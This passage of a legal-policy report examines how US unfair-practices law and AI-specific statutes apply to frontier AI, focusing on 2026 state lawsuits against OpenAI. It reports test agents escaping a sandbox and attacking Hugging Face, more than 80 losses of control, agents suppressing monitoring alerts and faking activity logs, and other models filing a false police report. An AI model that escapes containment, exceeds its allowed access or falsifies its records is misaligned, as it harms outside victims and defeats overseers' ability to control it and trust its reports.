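The FTC's natural reply is that the Constitution doesn't protect false advertising. The three groups accept that a company breaks the law if it promises one thing and secretly builds another. They object to the FTC inferring a general promise of accuracy and then deciding whether the AI's answers kept it. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and requiring any paper that lets its politics affect its coverage to change its practices or print a permanent warning, a rule few people would call consumer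 protection.

The disclosure remedy raises its own difficulty. The government can require sellers to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A notice that a tool adjusts its scores to meet Colorado law would probably qualify, but a notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would make the company endorse the government's opinion of its work. The three groups instead suggest disclosing system prompts, the written instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. These already exist, so companies would not have to write statements against themselves. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

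These limits affect some cases against dangerous AI more than others. An enforcer who objects to what a model tells people about politics, or even about pathogens, faces a serious free-speech argument. That argument is much weaker when the enforcer objects that a company let its agent break into another company's servers, because the complaint is about an act rather than an opinion.

### Who controls the FTC

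Congress designed the FTC to be somewhat independent of the president. It has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and the FTC Act lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that protection after President Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner who disagreed with him.

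In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of those grounds. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. In September the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the government asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The justices heard argument on 8 December, three days before Trump signed the AI order. The outcome determines whether a later president must keep commissioners who disagree. If a president can remove them at will, a new administration can change the FTC's reading of Section 5 within weeks.

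Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented in the Rytr case, but after the removals nobody was left to dissent from the 2026 proposal. The FTC announced the proposal with a statement from Ferguson that the final policy would advance "President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) told the commissioners that the proposal damaged the FTC's credibility as an independent agency by tying it to a political agenda.

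Presidential control of this kind matters more for a standard than for a rule. A president can tell the enforcers of a 15-day reporting deadline to ignore late reports, but cannot turn 15 days into 60. The word "deceptive" has no such fixed meaning, and in February 2025 Trump ordered officials, including those at independent agencies, not to contradict his or the attorney general's interpretation of the law. Judges still decide for themselves what Section 5 means, but only when a company refuses to settle.

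### Flexible, unstable or both

EPIC's comment shows how much the FTC's view of equity has changed. In April 2021, when Slaughter was acting chair, the agency published advice called *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*. In 2022 it charged a car dealership group with unfairness for making Black and Latino customers pay more. In the Rite Aid case, it stressed that the injuries fell especially on women and on Black, Asian and Latino shoppers. By 2026 the FTC's example of a suspicious hidden objective was "so-called 'equity'".

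| Question under Section 5 | FTC in 2021–2024 | FTC in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May a company make false claims about what its AI can do? | No (DoNotPay, Evolv) | No (Workado, Air AI) |
| Must a developer stop customers misusing a general tool? | Yes, in the Rytr case | No, unless it knows or has reason to know |
| How should a company treat unequal results across groups? | Test for them and prevent them | Disclose any correction that users would not expect |

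A company could satisfy both of the last two positions in the table by testing its system, correcting it and saying so. But a compliance officer who followed the 2021 advice without publicising the corrections could now be accused of deception.

Both sets of commissioners agreed about false factual claims, which decades of court decisions have largely settled. They disagreed about what an AI system ought to do, which courts have hardly addressed. On that evidence, Section 5 is stable where courts have settled its meaning and flexible where they have not, and much of what worries people about advanced AI falls in the unsettled part. This flexibility let the FTC raise the problem of hidden objectives without a new law, and a later commission could keep the principle and drop the politics. It is less useful to a developer choosing safeguards for the next five years, because the FTC could change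 its mind again before the model is obsolete.

This is one proposal, and the FTC has not yet charged anyone under it. If a court rejected the theory, Section 5 would become more predictable. The criticism may also have made the FTC more cautious.

Politics affects statutes too. Colorado passed its original AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. In April, a federal court had temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it, and the attorney general is the only official who can enforce its replacement. Any attorney general can choose not to enforce a specific law, just as the FTC can choose not to enforce Section 5. But a statute is harder to change than the FTC's interpretation of Section 5. Colorado's House voted 57–6 for the new law after public debate, and companies can read the new text. The FTC's new reading of "deceptive"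 needed two votes, and a future commission could withdraw it with as few.

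## What the pending cases test: dangerous models and the 2026 lawsuits

The FTC can change its reading of Section 5 with two votes, but state attorneys general enforce their own laws without its permission. Ten of them sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Florida and eight other states complained mostly about what ChatGPT tells its users. California complained about how OpenAI tests models not yet on sale, so its case is the most direct test so far of whether a general law on business practices covers a dangerous model.

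### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR, which examined the incident, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Since then OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks by its agents, including one on a foreign government's health database and one that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

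### What California alleges

State officials moved quickly. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states pressed the company for answers. California served a subpoena at the end of September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. By comparison, the FTC sued Wyndham about four years after the first breach of the company's network.

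California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in a San Francisco state court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials stop a public nuisance. A practice has to be only one of the three to violate the UCL, so each of the three gives Bonta a separate way to win.

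A practice is **fraudulent** under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company lied on purpose or that anyone relied on the lie. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly and kept them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. He says that OpenAI actually leaves out or removes protections during training and experiments that it builds into the models it releases. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.

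California's courts have never agreed on what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some judges weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, others ask whether it offends a policy in a particular statute or constitutional provision, and others borrow the federal test. Bonta would probably do best under the weighing test, because he could compare the harm with the modest cost of a better sandbox. Under the policy test, he could cite the laws against hacking. The federal test would probably be harder for him to meet because it requires substantial injury.

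Under the UCL's **unlawful** prong, a breach of almost any other law is also a breach of the UCL, so the state can sue over it. For example, in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly.

The caption doesn't cite SB 53, California's statute on frontier models, so Bonta does not appear to be suing for the penalties it provides. He could still bring it in as a borrowed law, and his charge that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles a breach of the statute's duty to follow a published safety framework. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February, when the company released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*. If Bonta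 wins without relying on SB 53, the case will be good evidence that a general law is enough for this kind of conduct. If he wins only by borrowing it, the case will support people who want specific statutes, because his UCL claim would have depended on one.

Public nuisance, a much older idea, lets officials stop someone from interfering with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, as a factory might by polluting a river. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. Courts in other states have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, declining to extend the state's nuisance law to opioid marketing. Nuisance law is separate from unfair-practices law, so if Bonta won on nuisance alone, the reach of the UCL would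 remain undecided.

### Eighty losses of control

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At a press conference, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

The number's value as evidence depends on how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each incident was and when it happened. Eighty failures would suggest that the sandbox hardly worked if OpenAI ran a few thousand tests, but not if it ran several million. An agent opening a forbidden web page is far less serious than hundreds of agents breaking into a company. Incidents before July would show that OpenAI had warning of the attack, while later ones would show that it had not yet fixed the problem.

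Bonta has had trouble getting such details. He says that OpenAI would not describe "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Its answers to his subpoenas were a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) treats this alleged obstruction as one of the main accusations in the case. By suing, Bonta gains the right to demand documents and question employees under oath, with a judge to settle disputes. But this is a slow way to find out about accidents, and it depends on an official who already suspects something, so an incident that no victim notices will probably never lead to a subpoena.

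### What California wants from OpenAI

Bonta is asking for civil penalties, an injunction that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and the profits from what he considers risky practices. The caption lists penalties rather than the damages some news reports mention, and penalties go to the government, not to Hugging Face or anyone else the agents harmed.

The UCL allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000, which is trivial for a company that Florida's lawyers value at over $850 billion. If the judge counts every Californian whom a false safety claim reached, a million people would make the maximum $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading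 marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on individual marketing communications. So the fraud claim could be expensive for OpenAI even though the hacking prompted the lawsuit.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint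 to respond in court, and the two sides often agree to extend that deadline, so OpenAI may not formally answer until 2027.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five OpenAI companies on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The ten counts include violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Uthmeier wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits.

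In Florida's complaint, Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, humiliated professionals who relied on it and weakened its users' critical thinking. He also accuses OpenAI of addicting children to a tool that imitates compassion in order to collect their data. Much of his deception case is about advertising. OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and its social media posts suggested trusting it with health care, without mentioning that it makes mistakes. Altman promoted one model as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Uthmeier contrasts these promotions with a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers to questions about world events. That figure covers several companies' products, so it is not an error rate for ChatGPT alone.

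Uthmeier also expressly gives up any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. He says he cites federal statutes only to show public policy and the standards that inform his claims. Florida's judges may rely on public policy more than the 1994 federal test allows. State law requires them to give great weight to federal interpretations, but in 2003 the Florida Supreme Court defined an unfair practice using the wording of the FTC's 1964 criteria, which include immoral or unscrupulous conduct. A state appeals court has since used the FTC's narrower 1980 test. If the older definition applies, Uthmeier's claim that Altman showed "utter disregard for the risk to human life" could itself count as evidence of unfairness.

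The suits of 14 October are eight separate cases in eight state courts, though they are often described as a single multistate case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia coordinated their filings, shared counsel and used long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat. Concern about AI is not confined to one party, but this group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in similar litigation against Meta in 2023.

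The main charge in the eight cases is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The alleged harms include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions that ChatGPT encouraged and losses from bad tax advice. The states also allege that OpenAI designed its models to flatter users and mimic emotion to make people depend on them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect.

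Penalties depend on each state's law. Iowa's consumer fraud statute, for example, allows up to $40,000 per violation. Iowa is the only one of the eight to bring a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The other complaints mention rogue agents mainly as further evidence that OpenAI is not as safe as it claims.

### A request to stop development

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL alone. They want a court to halt the companies' development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

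The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". Two days before the suit, Anthropic warned investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Shavell's theory predicts that liability will fail in almost exactly this situation. Shavell would give the problem to a regulator, but the groups are asking a judge to solve it with a law on business practices.

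Since voters amended the UCL in 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an association of doctors met this requirement by spending staff time and resources to counter an insurer's policy. The four groups could likewise say that they diverted resources to AI dangers, but the companies will reply that some of these groups exist to campaign against AI.

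| Plaintiff | Conduct at issue | People harmed or at risk | Likely hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and promising otherwise | Anyone who depends on an internet-connected system | That OpenAI's promises were specific, or that its testing was unfair |
| Florida and eight other states | Marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable | Users, especially children, and people whom users attacked | That ChatGPT caused the injuries |
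| Four nonprofit groups | Developing frontier models at all | The whole public | That the groups may sue, and that a judge should halt an industry's work |

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers. On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages.

The evidence the FTC collects may matter more than any case it brings. The agents' logs and OpenAI's instructions would show whether Ferguson is right to doubt that such systems escape human control. The FTC can also share evidence with state officials who promise to keep it confidential, so Bonta might get some of what OpenAI has refused to give him.

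If the FTC files a complaint, the easiest charge would be that a developer made false claims about safety, because commissioners of both parties have brought many cases over false claims. It could also charge a developer with hiding incidents, which would extend Ferguson's suggestion about companies that fail to disclose data breaches. Charging OpenAI with unfairness for careless testing would be the boldest choice, and close to Khan's position.

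### Whether the White House commitments are enforceable

Trump called the White House accord of 29 September "morally" binding, but deception law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about how it tracked them. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code. Adopting the code was voluntary, but deception law required Google's public claim that it complied to be true.

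An enforcer would have a strong case against a signatory that told hospitals it honoured the accord, then quietly released a model without a precaution the accord requires. The case would be much weaker if the company had signed at the White House but never mentioned the accord to customers.

People can rely on a promise without believing that they could sue over it, so a company would seem to have a poor argument if it claimed that nobody could have taken the accord for a guarantee after Trump's remark. The bigger difficulty is who might bring the case. The FTC is unlikely to act against the president's wishes, and he presented the accord as a success. State attorneys general can act without him under their own deception laws. But none of them can use the accord against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because it came two months before the signing.

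California has a firmer promise from OpenAI. In 2025 Bonta cleared the company's restructuring after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A state can enforce such an agreement without proving that the company misled consumers. But Bonta got the agreement only because OpenAI needed his approval to restructure, so he cannot use this method with every developer.

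### How the likely defences would fare

Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for facts a plaintiff expects to prove later. A complaint shows what enforcers think the law allows, and a court may disagree. OpenAI and the other defendants have several arguments, some much better than others.

OpenAI could argue that no consumer was injured, because Hugging Face was not buying anything from it when the agents attacked. Under Section 5, the Qchex ruling would probably defeat this defence, since it counted losses to people and companies that had no dealings with the website. The defence is weaker still against California's fraud claim, because the attorney general can seek penalties without proving any injury. It would become important if the judge chose the federal meaning of "unfair". Hugging Face's costs would then count, but the damage Bonta fears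 to power grids, hospitals and banks would not, because it has not happened and federal law excludes speculative harm.

Bonta's partial answer is that people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Everyone who runs a connected computer already bears a small share of this cost, and the FTC has long accepted that small losses to many people can add up. But to prove this cost, he would have to separate what businesses spent because of OpenAI's agents from what they would have spent anyway on protection from ordinary criminals.

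In Florida and the eight other states, people were undoubtedly hurt, but OpenAI can dispute that ChatGPT caused it, because a shooter made his own decision and someone in despair may have had many reasons for it. The Qchex and Wyndham rulings establish that another person's crime does not automatically excuse a company that made it easier, but the states would still have to show, case by case, that the conversations made a difference. OpenAI may also argue that the Constitution protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument from the maker of a companion chatbot, at an early stage of a suit by the mother of a boy who had killed himself.

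Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. He points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The counterargument is that nobody could have foreseen this attack, because it was a new kind of accident and OpenAI's agents used a flaw that no human had found. But a company can know it needs safeguards without predicting exactly how an attack will happen.

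The strongest evidence would be the warning signs that Bonta says OpenAI missed in the weeks before. He also cites an October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a November paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither can show what OpenAI knew in July, but both help to show that the danger continues and that a court order is needed. Foreseeability is central to Florida's negligence count and would matter a good deal to the unfairness claim, but a safety promise can be misleading under the UCL even if the company honestly believed it.

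The developers' own warnings may also hurt them, because the nonprofit groups and Bonta both use public statements about danger as evidence that the companies knew what might go wrong. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to publish less, though a developer that is selling shares must still disclose its main risks to investors.

Some of OpenAI's safety statements may be too vague to count as promises. A court would probably treat its statement that safety is "core to our mission" as the sort of thing any company says. A claim of constant oversight is more specific, and it is false if no one was watching. The eight states also point to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which a court could check against OpenAI's records. The outcome of the deception claims may therefore depend more on exact wording than on anything to do with AI.

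OpenAI might add that its blog posts and research papers are contributions to a public debate, not advertisements, and so have full constitutional protection. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). It held that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. Nike settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false. The court's reasoning seems to cover a post saying that OpenAI monitors its tests, but probably not a scientific paper about the difficulty of monitoring.

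**Judges should not design AI safety measures.** A judge would normally decide the UCL claim and the request to end the nuisance without a jury, so one person might have to decide how a sandbox should work. California courts sometimes refuse this kind of role. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court said that judges should stay out of a UCL dispute that would have drawn them into complex health-care policy. But courts usually refuse when an agency or legislature is better placed to act, and SB 53 does not create an agency that approves models before testing.

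The defence is much stronger against the nonprofit groups. A judge could easily tell whether a company had obeyed an order to stop all development, but would first have to decide that the order was justified despite all the benefits of new models. In Bonta's case, the judge would only have to weigh the benefits of testing without better safeguards. His harder task will be drafting an injunction precise enough to avoid the fault in the LabMD order. A duty to report every escape to the state within three days would probably pass, but a ban on internet access might rule out some legitimate tests.

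OpenAI might also argue that it has already fixed the problem, an argument that helped International Harvester avoid an order in 1984. But OpenAI is still testing more powerful models, and penalties for past violations do not depend on what a company does afterwards.

OpenAI could argue that the legislature has already dealt with risky tests, but this defence looks weak. SB 53 requires disclosure and does not prohibit such tests, so OpenAI could say that lawmakers considered the subject and chose disclosure, and that a judge should not use the general words of the UCL to go further. Under *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the leading case on the UCL, a court cannot call conduct unfair if another law permits it, but a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it. No provision of SB 53 permits developers to lose control of their agents. The defence would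 be much stronger if Congress passed the AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support, and if that bill displaced state law.

Pusateri's objection that Bonta singled out OpenAI is more a political point than a legal one. The nonprofit groups' complaint supports him on the facts, since it describes Anthropic models that gave the Philadelphia police a false report and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote data. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a federal appeals court held the owner liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs didn't have them. The judges reasoned that an entire industry may have been too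 slow to adopt a useful device.

### Rulings to watch for

OpenAI will probably begin by asking the San Francisco judge to dismiss some or all of Bonta's claims. The judge will have to assume that the facts Bonta alleges are true, as the judges in *Wyndham* did, so a ruling for Bonta would establish only that the UCL can cover the alleged conduct. A dismissal of the unfairness claim would be more informative, particularly if the judge held that testing a model inside a company is not the kind of practice the law covers.

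Several other rulings would reveal more:

- **The meaning of "unfair" in California.** If the judge adopts the federal test, the decision will also be a guide to how Section 5 might apply to agents.
- **The number of violations.** A count based on incidents would make the UCL a minor expense for a large developer, while a count based on people who received a false claim would make it a serious deterrent.
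- **The nonprofit groups' right to sue.** If they have it, private organisations could bring UCL cases over catastrophic risk without waiting for an attorney general.
- **Early decisions in the nine other states.** Judges in Florida, Iowa and elsewhere will be applying similar words to similar facts. If they reach different answers, OpenAI will have a better argument for a single federal law.
- **Any order to disclose the 80 incidents.** The records could settle what OpenAI knew before July, which no legal argument can do.

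A trial judge's decision would not bind other courts, and an appeal could take years. OpenAI could also settle first. Meta settled with the states in August 2026, and the plaintiffs in the eight cases are following much the same strategy as the states did. A settlement might improve OpenAI's testing sooner than a judgment would, but enforcers and developers still would not know whether the general law requires better testing.

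## What comparison with specific AI laws shows

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three months later Bonta sued over the same attack under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not mention AI. Bonta hasn't won anything yet, and one incident can't decide the argument, but this one is some evidence against the view that a specific law will cover such events better than a general one.

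### Three statutes and their duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause, in one incident, death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model's escape from control.

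A large developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, follow it, and give reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part in them;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally;
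- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The last duty, which also applies to smaller frontier developers, is not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

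New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and must write more detailed frameworks. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

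The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must prove its compliance another way, according to METR's 2026 comparison of frontier laws. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

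These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

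Illinois has since passed a third state law, SB 315, which resembles California's but will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a general-purpose model, and California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53. The closest thing to an enforcement case is a complaint that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. Nolan reported that the group said OpenAI had put the model in that category and released it without the safeguards. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. A law that holds companies to their own promises leaves them a good deal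 of room to argue that a promise was ambiguous or did not apply. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had carried out the attack. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna's plan would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). None of these seems close to passing.

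### The laws side by side

| | Unfair-practices authority | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before harm | Do not deceive, and do not cause likely injury that fails the unfairness test | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, in more detail | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model |
| Incident reporting | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
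| Access to information | Subpoenas, one investigation at a time | Published reports and confidential summaries | Published reports and filings with the state | Documents on demand, and tests by officials |
| Who is protected | Consumers, including some outsiders | The public, against catastrophes only | The public, against catastrophes only | The EU public, including its health, safety and rights |
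| Penalties | FTC: usually none for a first violation. States: often thousands of dollars per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Whistleblowers | No protection in Section 5 | Safety staff who report catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | New York's general law protects employees who report lawbreaking or public danger | The EU's general whistleblowing rules |

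AI-specific laws are much better at alerting officials to problems they don't yet know about, but unfair-practices law covers far more kinds of harm. None of the injuries in Florida's complaint about ChatGPT, such as suicides and bad medical advice, comes near SB 53's threshold of 50 people in a single incident.

SB 53 is also more lenient about untrue statements, excusing those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Section 5's ban on deception and the Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraud have no such exception, so an honest but wrong assurance about a sandbox could violate those laws while complying with SB 53.

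SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which Section 5 has never done, though it protects them less than its supporters first proposed. The law forbids a developer to punish employees who assess or manage safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal officials or certain colleagues. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees covered. Other employees have to rely on California's general employment law, which protects people who report a breach of a statute but is less help to those who report a danger that no statute forbids.

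### Why the attack fell outside SB 53

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, a death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

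Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this definition to the attack a few days after OpenAI acknowledged it. The agents might have deceived the company, or they might only have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so an unplanned attack on a real business was probably outside the test's purpose. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to show, because the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody. Snow gave the state's view before METR reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes the deception easier to show, but it does little to show increased catastrophic risk.

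Arnold and Llerena object that officials would need a report to learn whether one was due. Even when one is due, a developer has to supply only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The developer does not have to explain how the sandbox worked or whether anyone had seen warning signs, which are the facts Bonta has been trying to get from OpenAI.

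The lack of a duty to report may have done little harm in this case, since OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the attack five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, although it is unclear how much the company knew before then. The gap in the law mattered more for an incident in May, when agents linked to OpenAI took over a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, and according to Mission Local, it remained secret until Reuters reported it in September. If a state official had heard about it in May, the state would have had two months' warning before the Hugging Face attack.

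Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as an incident, set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and did not require proof of deception. But like SB 53, it required an incident to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That is the hardest condition to meet, and OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about it. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a kill switch, which might have done more than the reporting duty.

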